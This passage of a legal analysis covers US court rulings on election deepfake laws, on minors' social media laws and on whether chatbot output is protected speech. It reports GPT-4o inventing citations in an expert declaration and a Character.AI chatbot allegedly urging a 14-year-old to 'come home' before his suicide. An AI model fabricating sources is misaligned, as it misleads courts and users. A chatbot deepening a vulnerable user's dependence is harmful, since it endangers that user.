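Kohls challenged Minnesota's law on 27 September 2024, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to block the law. She reasoned that the law does not cover parody, because parody is by definition something nobody could reasonably take as fact. Since Kohls had labelled his videos as parody, she concluded that he faced no threat of prosecution and had no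 standing to sue.

The Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, agreed on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Kohls had also argued that the law would deter other people from sharing his work. The judges replied that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and that he had offered no evidence that the law had deterred anyone.

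In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kohls's lawyers objected that the statute has no exception for labelled parody, and that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title but not in the video. They also argued that under Supreme Court precedent a speaker only has to show that a law "arguably" covers his speech. This is a good objection, because a federal court's reading of a state criminal law does not bind the state's courts, but the Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case. Losing still gives Kohls some practical protection, since Minnesota argued that his videos were legal. But a satirist who wants the same protection now has good reason to add a label, which is roughly what California tried to require.

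Franson had standing because her repost carried no label, but she had voted for the law in 2023 and waited 16 months to sue. She argued that the 2024 amendments had changed her position, but the court found that they had not altered the basic ban. Courts usually treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable harm, and Giles excused a six-month wait in Virginia. Franson's case shows that a long enough delay can outweigh that rule. In July 2026 a judge cited the case when refusing xAI a last-minute order against Minnesota's separate ban on nudification tools.

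The plaintiffs' own strategy also hurt them more than the delay did. They agreed to pause the case during their year-long appeal because they wanted the Eighth Circuit's "guidance" on the constitutional claims, which the judges declined to give. The court pointed out that the case could probably have moved towards a final ruling during that year.

### The expert's invented citations

Minnesota had hired Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies social media, to explain why ordinary debate could not counteract deepfakes. His declaration cited sources that did not exist. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) reports that Hancock used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with a draft and left placeholders for references he meant to add later, including one to an article of his own. The model filled the placeholders with invented references, and he did not notice.

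Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to consider a corrected version. She wrote that the error "shatters his credibility with this court", according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025). The exclusion did not affect the outcome, because Hancock's evidence concerned the free-speech claim and she decided the motion on irreparable harm. It may matter later if a court applies strict scrutiny. Minnesota, which still has a second expert, would then probably need to prove that corrections are inadequate, and California lost partly because it could not prove this.

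### X Corp.'s separate suit in Minnesota

X Corp. sued separately over the Minnesota law in 2025, raising constitutional claims and a claim under Section 230. Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit decided Kohls's appeal but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

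In December 2025 she ruled that X Corp. lacked standing for that claim too. A company violates the Minnesota law only if it distributes a deepfake with the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. X Corp. had presented no evidence that it ever did so, and its lawyer admitted as much. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that the company is "agnostic" about why users post deepfakes. X Corp. won in California because AB 2655 imposed duties directly on platforms. The Minnesota law may hardly affect a platform that only hosts users' posts, which makes it harder for a platform to challenge.

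X Corp.'s constitutional claims could still lead to a ruling on whether the law is valid. After the Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, the court put Kohls's case on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

### Hawaii, and the laws that remain

Hawaii's Act 191, signed in July 2024, resembled AB 2839. It criminalized recklessly distributing deceptive election media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the media carried a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident sued in June 2025, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on 30 January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), Calvert welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

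The Babylon Bee passed the standing test that Kohls failed in Minnesota. When deciding standing, courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes Hawaii, accept a plaintiff's reading of a law if it is arguable. Hawaii settled the case in May 2026, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free-Speech Law in Hawaii*, so an appeals court is unlikely to review Park's decision.

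| Law | Main rule | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No deceptive election media likely to harm a candidate or confidence in a result; labels on parody | Unconstitutional; the state may not enforce it against the three plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms must block or label deceptive election content | Section 230 overrides it; California has appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | No reckless distribution of deceptive election media without a disclaimer | Unconstitutional; permanently blocked |
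| Minnesota section 609.771 | No realistic deepfakes made without consent and meant to affect an election | In force; no ruling on whether it is constitutional |

More than half the states have election-deepfake laws, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for such laws (The Washington Times, 2026). The decisions of Mendez and Park do not bind judges in those states. Minnesota can keep enforcing its law during the litigation (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). Other states should not infer much from this, because Minnesota's law survived on the grounds that one plaintiff had labelled his videos and the other had sued late. A ban limited to lies about voting procedures would probably be easier to defend than any of the four.

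## Appeals courts begin to side with the states, 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, trial judges had blocked laws on minors' use of social media in nine states. But between March and October 2026, three federal appeals courts threw out all or part of the injunctions against laws in California, Ohio, Florida and Georgia. Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 had already improved the states' position by applying intermediate scrutiny to laws that restricted access to online speech and upholding them.

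### TikTok and the threat from China

In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued and asked for strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, an aim unrelated to what people post. Courts are normally suspicious of a law that names one company, but TikTok's size and Chinese ownership gave Congress a reason to treat it differently. TikTok proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing, but intermediate scrutiny did not require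 Congress to choose the mildest measure that might work.

The government also wanted to prevent China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw on the app. That aim is harder to describe as content-neutral, since it concerns which videos people see. The Court avoided that question by finding that Congress would have passed the law because of its concerns about data alone.

States can use only part of this reasoning. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis, and no state can claim that a foreign adversary controls Instagram. The opinion also helps platforms, because the Court accepted that closing an app with 170 million American users burdens those users' expression. Judge Eric Clay of the Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from Ohio and Tennessee, quoted that passage in 2026 when he rejected Ohio's claim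 that its law did not regulate speech.

### Age checks for pornography

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on 27 June 2025, helped the states more. The Texas law in that case requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Sites can use government identification or a method based on transaction records.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, began with the settled rule that a state may keep children from material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, and that shops have long asked young customers for identification. He therefore considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law survived that test because Texas had an important interest in shielding children and had chosen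 an established way to do it. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, wrote that the law burdened adults' access to protected speech because of its content, and that Texas should have had to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

Thomas's argument depends on speech that children have no right to see, and most posts on Instagram or YouTube are not in that category. The Court held in *Brown*, the video game case, that minors have substantial speech rights. On a narrow reading, *Free Speech Coalition* therefore has little bearing on a law that keeps a 15-year-old from reading the news on a social network.

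But Thomas also wrote that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification, and states can quote that sentence in almost any case about age checks. It weakens the argument, largely about the burden on adults, that persuaded a judge to block Arkansas's first law in 2023. Masnick (2026), in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling*, blames the technology industry for mostly staying out of the Texas case because it did not want to defend pornographic sites. Techdirt, which published his article, had warned that the ruling would probably spread to other kinds of website.

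### Mississippi's law stays in force

Seven weeks later, the Supreme Court intervened again, in *NetChoice v. Fitch*. Mississippi had passed its law after a teenager who was a victim of sextortion on Instagram died by suicide (Howe, *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children's access to social media*). Companies that break it face civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as well as criminal penalties.

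The Fifth Circuit gave no reasons when it suspended the injunction protecting eight NetChoice members. NetChoice told the Supreme Court that Mississippi was about to transform the internet before any judge had explained why the law was constitutional. The state's attorney general, Lynn Fitch, answered that the law had applied to other social media sites for more than a year. She said NetChoice could not name one person who had complained about losing access, or one platform that had shut down or struggled to comply.

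The justices left the law in force, also without giving reasons. Only Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote, writing that the law was probably invalid but that NetChoice had not shown enough harm. His view is consistent with Fitch's argument, though he did not say that the argument persuaded him.

Lower courts can learn very little about the law from an unexplained order, and the other justices may have had different reasons. In practice, though, large platforms had to obey a statute that a member of the majority considered probably invalid.

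### California: a facial challenge without a record

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sent the case over California's Age-Appropriate Design Code back to the trial judge to work out everything the law covered. On 12 March 2026 the same three appeals judges found that NetChoice had still not supplied the evidence needed to do that.

NetChoice had tried to avoid the exercise by arguing that the whole code was content-based and therefore failed in every application. The code applies to online services "likely to be accessed by children", and NetChoice argued that nobody could apply this definition without judging a service's content. The trial judge agreed.

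Judge Milan Smith, writing for the appeals court, tested the argument against the definition's six indicators. Some concern content, such as whether a service has cartoons or celebrities that appeal to children. Two others depend only on who uses the service, which a company can often see in data it already has. Any one indicator is enough to bring a service under the code, so a payment or ride-sharing app could be covered because many children use it, whatever it shows them. Smith could not tell how many such apps there were, because NetChoice had discussed only companies that publish content.

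He also distinguished seven trial court rulings that NetChoice cited, including those in Georgia, Mississippi and Arkansas. The laws in those cases targeted social media and defined it by the kind of speech a site carried. NetChoice's argument may therefore still work against a law like Virginia's, which exempts news and sport.

Smith lifted the injunction against the code's age rule, which requires a company either to estimate which users are children or to give all users the privacy protections meant for children. A company that chooses the second option can publish what it likes without checking anyone's age. California had also presented evidence of ways to estimate age without collecting more data. Smith did not declare the rule valid, however. He told the trial judge to reconsider it, partly because one phrase in the rule might still require companies to assess content.

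The court agreed with the trial judge that California's limits on data use were too vague. The state argued that a company would know not to connect a child with a sexual abuser or recommend tobacco. Smith thought those cases were easy and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. California also argued that family courts apply a "best interests" standard every day. But a family judge studies one child's circumstances, while a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product. The ban on "dark patterns", meaning designs that impair users' choices, failed for similar reasons. *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) reports that other states' design codes contain the same terms. Those codes may therefore be open to the same challenge.

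EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) describes the decision as the court's third rebuke of NetChoice's overbroad tactics. The judges were impatient with NetChoice, but they also conceded that cataloguing every application of such a law might be unrealistic. A very broad law could therefore be almost impossible to challenge on its face. NetChoice had also pleaded as-applied claims, which offered another route, but it gave them only one sentence in its request for an injunction.

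### Ohio: three judges and three opinions

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), decided on 18 June, two of the three judges on a Sixth Circuit panel reversed the final judgment against Ohio's parental-consent law, which applies to children under 16. The two judges rejected the free-speech claim for different reasons.

Judge Clay and Judge Alice Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of children who use its members' platforms. Clay saw a conflict of interest, reasoning that the companies might profit from habits that harm those children and that a well-informed child might want the law's protection. Ohio had submitted a study estimating that six platforms earned nearly $11 billion in 2022 from advertising to American minors. Judge Patricia Giles had taken the opposite view on whether NetChoice could assert children's rights in Virginia four months earlier.

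NetChoice could still argue that the law restricted its members' own speech. Clay agreed and applied strict scrutiny because the law was content-based in two ways. It let officials consider a site's subject matter and whether it featured child celebrities when deciding if the site was aimed at children, and it exempted comment sections on established news outlets.

He then found that the law passed strict scrutiny, which few laws do. He reasoned that Ohio was addressing the effects of unsupervised use rather than the ideas children might encounter, and that a parent's involvement would itself reduce the harm. In his view, publicising existing parental controls would not be enough, because children can move to platforms their parents have never heard of.

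Clay also considered Ohio's evidence stronger than California's in *Brown*. Ohio relied heavily on a 2023 advisory from the U.S. Surgeon General, which acknowledged that most of the research showed only correlation. The record also included better evidence from Facebook's staggered rollout across colleges, which was close to a natural experiment. Researchers linked Facebook's arrival to a 9% rise in depression over the baseline and a 12% rise in anxiety, but they studied college students rather than children under 16.

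His reasoning on tailoring is weaker. He faulted NetChoice for not identifying members whose sites lacked the harmful features, although strict scrutiny requires the state to prove that its law fits the problem. He also distinguished *Brown* on the ground that Ohio wanted to involve parents, not to enforce their presumed disapproval, but a child whose parent never answers the request is excluded whichever purpose the state had.

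Batchelder held that NetChoice had not shown what the law covered, as *Moody* requires, and she did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment. She also doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test. The parties had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, and not to use expert witnesses. The lack of evidence hurt NetChoice, which had the burden of proving its facial challenge. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented because he thought that NetChoice could represent young users and that the law failed strict scrutiny.

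Only Clay found that the law satisfied strict scrutiny, and his view on that point does not bind later panels. The Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026) nevertheless presents the decision as the court's agreement that parents should have a say in what children see online. Masnick makes a similar mistake when he attacks Clay's analysis as the majority opinion. NetChoice indicated that it would appeal, according to *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent* (So, 2026).

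### Florida and Georgia: content-neutral laws

The Eleventh Circuit gave the states their clearest win on the substance. Florida's HB 3, which bans accounts for children under 14, applies to platforms that use information about users to recommend content and have at least one listed "addictive feature", such as autoplay or infinite scroll, according to the Media Law Resource Center's *Digital Media*. At least 10% of a platform's users under 16 must also spend an average of two hours a day there, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*.

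The Eleventh Circuit first let Florida enforce HB 3 during the appeal, by two votes to one, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025). The majority thought the law would probably survive intermediate scrutiny and emphasised how few platforms it covered. In dissent, Judge Robin Rosenbaum called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face" (WUSF, 2025). She considered it a categorical ban on minors' speech on those platforms, and objected that adults would also have to prove their age.

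On 14 October 2026 a panel unanimously threw out the injunction. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that HB 3 applied regardless of the topics or ideas on a platform, and that Truth Social was as likely to be affected as Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). In a second ruling that day, the court sent Florida's enforcement case against Snapchat's owner, Snap, back to state court.

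A day later the Eleventh Circuit also lifted the injunction against Georgia's law. It found that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. The law requires platforms to verify every user's age and get a parent's permission for anyone under 16, as MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026) explains.

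Under Newsom's approach, a legislature that exempts news sites so that children can keep reading them risks strict scrutiny, while one that excludes children from every kind of speech on a platform may face only intermediate scrutiny. Florida's ban restricts a 13-year-old far more than Virginia's one-hour limit would have, yet it was easier to defend. Courts use content neutrality to detect censorship of particular ideas, but it is a poor measure of how much speech a law prevents.

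### Tennessee: NetChoice gets another chance

The states did not win every appeal. In late August 2026 the Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's attempt to block Tennessee's law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). The trial judge had refused an injunction in 2025 without deciding whether the law was valid.

Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Lobby Fights to Strike Down Ohio, Tennessee Laws* (2026) reported that lawyers had argued the two states' appeals on the same day in February. The laws differ in ways that could matter. Tennessee requires platforms to verify users' ages and to get a parent's consent for everyone under 18. Ohio's cutoff is 16, and its lawyer told the trial judge that companies could rely on the age a user gives, so adults there have no identity check to challenge. No Sixth Circuit majority has ruled that parental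 consent passes strict scrutiny, so the Tennessee judge still has to consider that question.

### Drafting that held up on appeal

Florida and California both did well in court with definitions based on a platform's audience. A judge doesn't need to read any posts to apply a rule about how many young users a platform has or how many hours they spend on it. Florida also listed design features, which tied the law to the problem it was meant to solve.

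California's age rule offers another model because a company can avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections meant for children. NetChoice then has to explain how the rule restricts the speech of a company that checks no one's age. This approach suits rules on privacy settings and data collection, but it doesn't work for laws meant to keep children off a platform altogether.

Parental consent rules are less secure. Florida and Georgia can enforce theirs for now, and Ohio's survived partly because the record was limited. A teenager who sued in her own name would not have NetChoice's conflict of interest, and could describe exactly which speech the rule prevented.

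California still could not enforce duties that depended on undefined terms such as "well-being", or its requirement that companies report on children's exposure to harmful content. Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* lists the reporting requirement and the ban on dark patterns among the provisions that remain blocked.

### How long the laws were blocked

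The table counts from the first court order or the date the law was due to take effect, whichever came later.

| Law | Signed | Due to take effect | First blocked | Block lifted | Months out of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida moderation law (SB 7072) | 24 May 2021 | 1 July 2021 | 30 June 2021 | Main restrictions still blocked in June 2026 | 59 by 18 June 2026 |
| California design code | 15 September 2022 | 1 July 2024 | 18 September 2023 | 3 April 2026, in part | 14 to 21 |
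| Ohio parental-consent law | 4 July 2023 | 15 January 2024 | 9 January 2024 | Appeals ruling on 18 June 2026 | At least 29 |
| Florida teen ban (HB 3) | 25 March 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 6 |

California's figure is a range because the Ninth Circuit threw out most of the first injunction in August 2024 and the second came seven months later. The lower number excludes those seven months. *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026) notes that the block ended for many provisions when the appeals court formally returned the case to the trial judge. Ohio's figure is a minimum because the trial judge still had to carry out the appeals court's ruling.

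Ohio's law and Florida's teen ban fared differently mostly because of what happened during the appeals. The Eleventh Circuit suspended the Florida injunction after less than six months, while the Ohio injunction stayed in place until the Sixth Circuit ruled. A state that cannot get an injunction suspended during its appeal may wait years to enforce its law, even if it wins.

### Who pays the lawyers

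NetChoice also asked Ohio to pay its legal fees. It sued under Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. In such suits, Section 1988 allows a judge to make the losing side pay the "prevailing party" a reasonable attorney's fee. In practice this favours plaintiffs, because a state that wins can usually recover its fees only if the suit was frivolous.

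The Supreme Court narrowed the rule on attorney's fees in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia had suspended the licences of drivers who failed to pay court fines. Some of them won a preliminary injunction, but the legislature repealed the law before trial, which ended the case. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the drivers had not prevailed. A preliminary injunction reflects only a judge's prediction of who will win, and a plaintiff needs lasting relief from a judge to collect fees.

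On the rulings so far, NetChoice could not claim legal fees for its injunctions against any of the four laws in the table. Three of the cases have produced only preliminary relief, and the Sixth Circuit reversed the final judgment in Ohio. Arkansas and Louisiana are more likely to owe fees because they lost final judgments, though a reversal on appeal would remove that risk. Every state pays for its own defence, whatever the outcome.

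Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in *Lackey*, warned that the ruling would discourage lawyers from taking civil rights cases. That is a more serious problem for drivers who cannot pay a fine than for an association whose members include Google and Meta. But the ruling also affects technology cases, because a state that loses an early ruling can now repeal its law and owe no legal fees. A plaintiff that wants to recover its fees therefore has a reason to keep litigating until final judgment.

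### Delay and early protection

What was lost during the months in the table depends on whether each law is valid. An injunction delays whatever good a valid law would have done, but it protects people's rights from an invalid one while the courts decide the case.

Ohio is the best example of delay, since the state won but lost at least 29 months of enforcement. Florida's teen ban was also delayed, though for less time. The Florida Attorney General (2025) told the Eleventh Circuit that the injunction had blocked a pending enforcement action against a platform that was openly breaking the law. Classifying either case as a delay is provisional, because the Ohio judges decided that NetChoice had failed to prove its case, and the Florida judges were reviewing a preliminary order.

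Most of the 59 months in the Florida moderation case look more like protection than delay. After *Moody*, Florida probably cannot dictate how Facebook ranks candidates' posts, although parts of the law might be valid for other services. In California, the same injunction protected companies from data rules that were probably too vague and delayed an age rule that NetChoice had not shown to be invalid.

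California's 2005 video game law is the strongest argument for blocking challenged laws before they take effect. Courts blocked it from the start, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2011. Without an injunction, the state could have spent more than five years penalizing shops for selling games that children had a right to buy.

A judge who rules before the evidence is complete will sometimes be wrong, but a narrower order reduces the harm from a mistake. In the teen-ban case, the trial judge let Florida keep enforcing a parent's right to have the account of a child under 16 deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida's Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily* (2025). The final Ohio injunction, by contrast, barred the state from enforcing any part of its law against any company, including those that had never joined NetChoice.

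## Whether what an AI model says is protected speech

Laws on social media mostly concern posts that people wrote. A chatbot composes each reply on request, and usually nobody at the company reads it before the user does. A court reviewing a limit on those replies therefore has to decide whether they are speech and, if so, whose. The question also comes up when someone sues over harm from a chatbot, because the First Amendment limits private claims such as defamation, as it does statutes.

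### Tools and speech products

Tim Wu's *Machine Speech* (2013) appeared nine years before ChatGPT, but lawyers can still apply its central distinction to chatbots. Wu, a law professor at Columbia, objected to the view that the First Amendment covers a program's output whenever the program is meant to communicate a message. A car alarm would pass that test, because it uses sensors to detect whether somebody is breaking into the car and sends a message that everybody understands.

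Wu thought courts already handled such cases by withholding protection from communication that mainly performs a task. A telephone company carries messages without speaking itself, and a navigational chart conveys information for steering a ship. He therefore distinguished communication tools, such as typewriters, from "speech products", such as newspapers and video games, which carry their makers' ideas.

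On this view, Google's search engine is a tool because it points to pages that Google neither wrote nor endorsed. The next year, a federal judge took the opposite view of Baidu's search results. Wu made an exception for censorship. If Congress ordered Google to demote sites that criticise Congress, he expected courts to apply the First Amendment whatever they thought of search engines in general.

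Wu came closest to today's chatbots when he discussed "automated concierges", programs that give personal recommendations. He compared them to doctors, who may be liable for malpractice if they give a patient a grossly mistaken diagnosis but are probably not liable if they publish a medical error in a book. Wu expected courts to protect a restaurant guide that reflected its programmer's bias towards French cooking, but not one that merely extrapolated from the user's past choices.

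A chatbot fits neither description well. It may answer a user's question about her symptoms, as a doctor would, and then write her an essay on tax policy, which is more like a book. Wu's distinction suits a program with one job. For a general-purpose chatbot, a court would have to apply it to each kind of use, which would make it harder for a company to show that a law is invalid on its face.

### Developers, users and listeners

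In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the First Amendment may protect an AI program's output because of the rights of the people who build or use it. They accept that the program itself has no constitutional rights and no self to express.

Developers decide what a model learns from and use human feedback to encourage some kinds of answer and discourage others. Volokh and his co-authors compare developers to a publisher that founds a newspaper and hires reporters, but they are not sure the comparison works. Companies do many things that influence what they say, such as firing people, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of them. Models also produce sentences that nobody at the company expected. Another law professor, Dan Burk, compares AI output to patterns in clouds, which may mean something to the viewer although nobody put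 the meaning there.

Users have a stronger claim to be the speaker when they use a model to write something they will publish. Several federal appeals courts protect people who film the police in public, because a recording lets them speak about the event later. A ban on using the camera would restrict speech even though the camera itself does not speak. Volokh and colleagues make the same argument about AI programs used as writing tools. The argument is weaker when a user only wants an answer.

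They therefore rely most on the user's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The sender was a foreign government, so the Court relied on the rights of the person receiving the mail. Courts have also said that the dead have no constitutional rights, but nobody thinks the government can therefore ban books by dead authors such as Machiavelli.

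Volokh and his co-authors imagine a state that restricts AI output about abortion or climate change. That state would very probably lose in court. But it would also lose under Wu's exception for censorship, which does not require treating every chatbot reply as speech. The example therefore does not show how courts should treat a law meant to stop a model from helping a poisoner.

An obvious objection to the argument from listeners' rights is that people did the speaking in the older cases. *The Listener's First Amendment* answers that those decisions did not depend on the speaker having a First Amendment claim. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the other side, arguing that AI output needs an intention behind it to count as speech, just as the crash of a falling tree does not become speech because somebody hears it. The comparison is a little unfair, since companies build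 chatbots to produce sentences that people understand, although intending a chatbot to produce sentences is different from intending to say any particular one.

### The case against protection

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, built his argument on that gap. He claimed that when a model answers a question, nobody communicates anything, or at least nobody with First Amendment rights does. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He was concerned about the practical effect of protecting outputs. A rule that lets a model explain how to make bubble bath but not a toxin depends on the content of the answer, so it would ordinarily face strict scrutiny if the answer were protected speech.

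Salib began with what developers intend their products to say. The video game *Papers, Please* makes the player a border agent in a totalitarian state, and a version that praised totalitarian rule would have defeated its designer's purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, did not build GPT-4 to say anything in particular. The model can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers probably have no views. When Anthropic's model Claude named Paul as its favourite Beatle, it was not malfunctioning, even if everyone at Anthropic prefers George.

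Developers also lack control over individual answers. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that determine a model's output, and people cannot interpret those numbers well enough to predict how the model will answer a new question. Salib therefore thought that even a developer who tried to express a specific message through a general-purpose model would find it very hard.

Salib made a similar argument about users. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine, the haiku is Betty's speech. It becomes Amber's only if she recites it, and a user likewise adopts a chatbot's slogan by posting it. Salib concluded that a safety law could limit what a model generates without limiting what its users publish. The cases about filming the police complicate this argument, because courts protect a recording even though it is not yet anybody's speech when the camera makes it.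 Salib answered that a model can be a tool for speaking, but that courts review limits on such tools less strictly than limits on speech.

An AI model has no rights of its own to assert. The Constitution generally does not protect foreigners abroad, and it does not protect animals. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, because a cat is not a person. Salib argued that a company also cannot claim protection for words that are no human being's speech, because corporations have speech rights only so that people do not lose theirs by forming a corporation.

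The remaining argument for protection rests on the listener's rights. Salib relied on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court recognised their interest in hearing him, but it did not apply strict scrutiny and upheld the refusal because the government had a legitimate reason. Salib inferred that the right to listen is weak when the speaker has no rights.

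Cass Sunstein, another law professor, thinks *Mandel* is about immigration and has little bearing on listeners in general. Salib answered with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court strongly protected a foreign union organiser who was already in the United States and therefore had speech rights. The comparison does not fully answer Sunstein, because Mandel and Bridges also differed in immigration status, and courts defer to the government most when it decides whom to let in.

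*Lamont* is a bigger problem for Salib's position. The sender in that case also had no First Amendment rights, and nobody was asking to enter the country, but the Court still struck down the law. A limit on what Americans may read on their own screens is more like that law than a visa decision. *Mandel* is also a troubling model because the statute in that case excluded people for advocating communism. If courts reviewed AI laws as leniently, it is not obvious how they would stop a state from banning chatbots that defend an unpopular view.

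Even if Salib is right, the First Amendment still applies in a weaker form. He argues that courts should review many AI laws roughly as they review rules about loudspeakers or theatres, under intermediate scrutiny or something milder. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how strong a state's reasons for a law must be.

*First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) replied that developers refine their models to produce some content and avoid other content, so the output reflects their outlook at least in part. This is convincing when a model declines to write a racist joke because its developer trained it not to, but much less convincing for the rootworms. A court could accept both points and treat only some replies as the developer's speech, but it would then have to decide which ones.

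Scholars were still divided in 2026 over whether AI output is protected speech. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that denying it protection would remove human agency from a new way of communicating. A speaker in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* argues that the First Amendment protects only natural people, even though AI can inform listeners. The two sides are closer than they sound, because defenders of protection also base it mainly on the rights of human users.

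### Questions from four justices

Four members of the Supreme Court raised a related doubt in *Moody*, the 2024 case about social media feeds. In a concurrence, Justice Barrett imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide which posts qualify. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice. Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, noted that even the people who build such models do not really understand the models' decisions, and asked whether those decisions are as expressive as human ones.

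Neither justice answered the question, and both were discussing the removal of other people's posts. Barrett's doubt depends on how much the owners have decided. An instruction to remove hateful posts expresses a policy, though it leaves much undecided. A chatbot's developer may have decided even less about a particular reply, since the user chooses the subject and often the point of view. Barrett's reasoning therefore weakens a developer's claim to be the speaker, but it does not directly address a user's right to read the reply.

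### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida faced the issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage, he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, grew withdrawn and left his basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the chatbot had urged him to "come home" to it.

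His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them. Garcia claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that the app was not a product. Other plaintiffs had blamed films, music or games for a death and lost, and the company contended that "the medium makes no difference", Courthouse News reported. Garcia replied that text predicted by a program is not speech, and that even if it were, harmful output of this kind would be unprotected, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

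Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. According to the Free Speech Center, she agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to media that are already protected, and she wanted to know how they were similar. She also drew on Barrett's concurrence.

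Courthouse News overstated Conway's decision when it reported that she had found the company's language models are not speech. She declined to dismiss the case based on the company's thin argument, and the company could have made a fuller one later with evidence.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman criticised Conway for asking why "words strung together" by a model are speech, since stringing words together is what speech is. Conway's wording is hard to defend. But Goldman conceded that she could fairly have asked who was speaking, and he thought the defendants had invited the confusion. By her account, they had relied on their users' right to receive the replies instead of claiming their own right to publish them. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also treated the ruling as a mistake.

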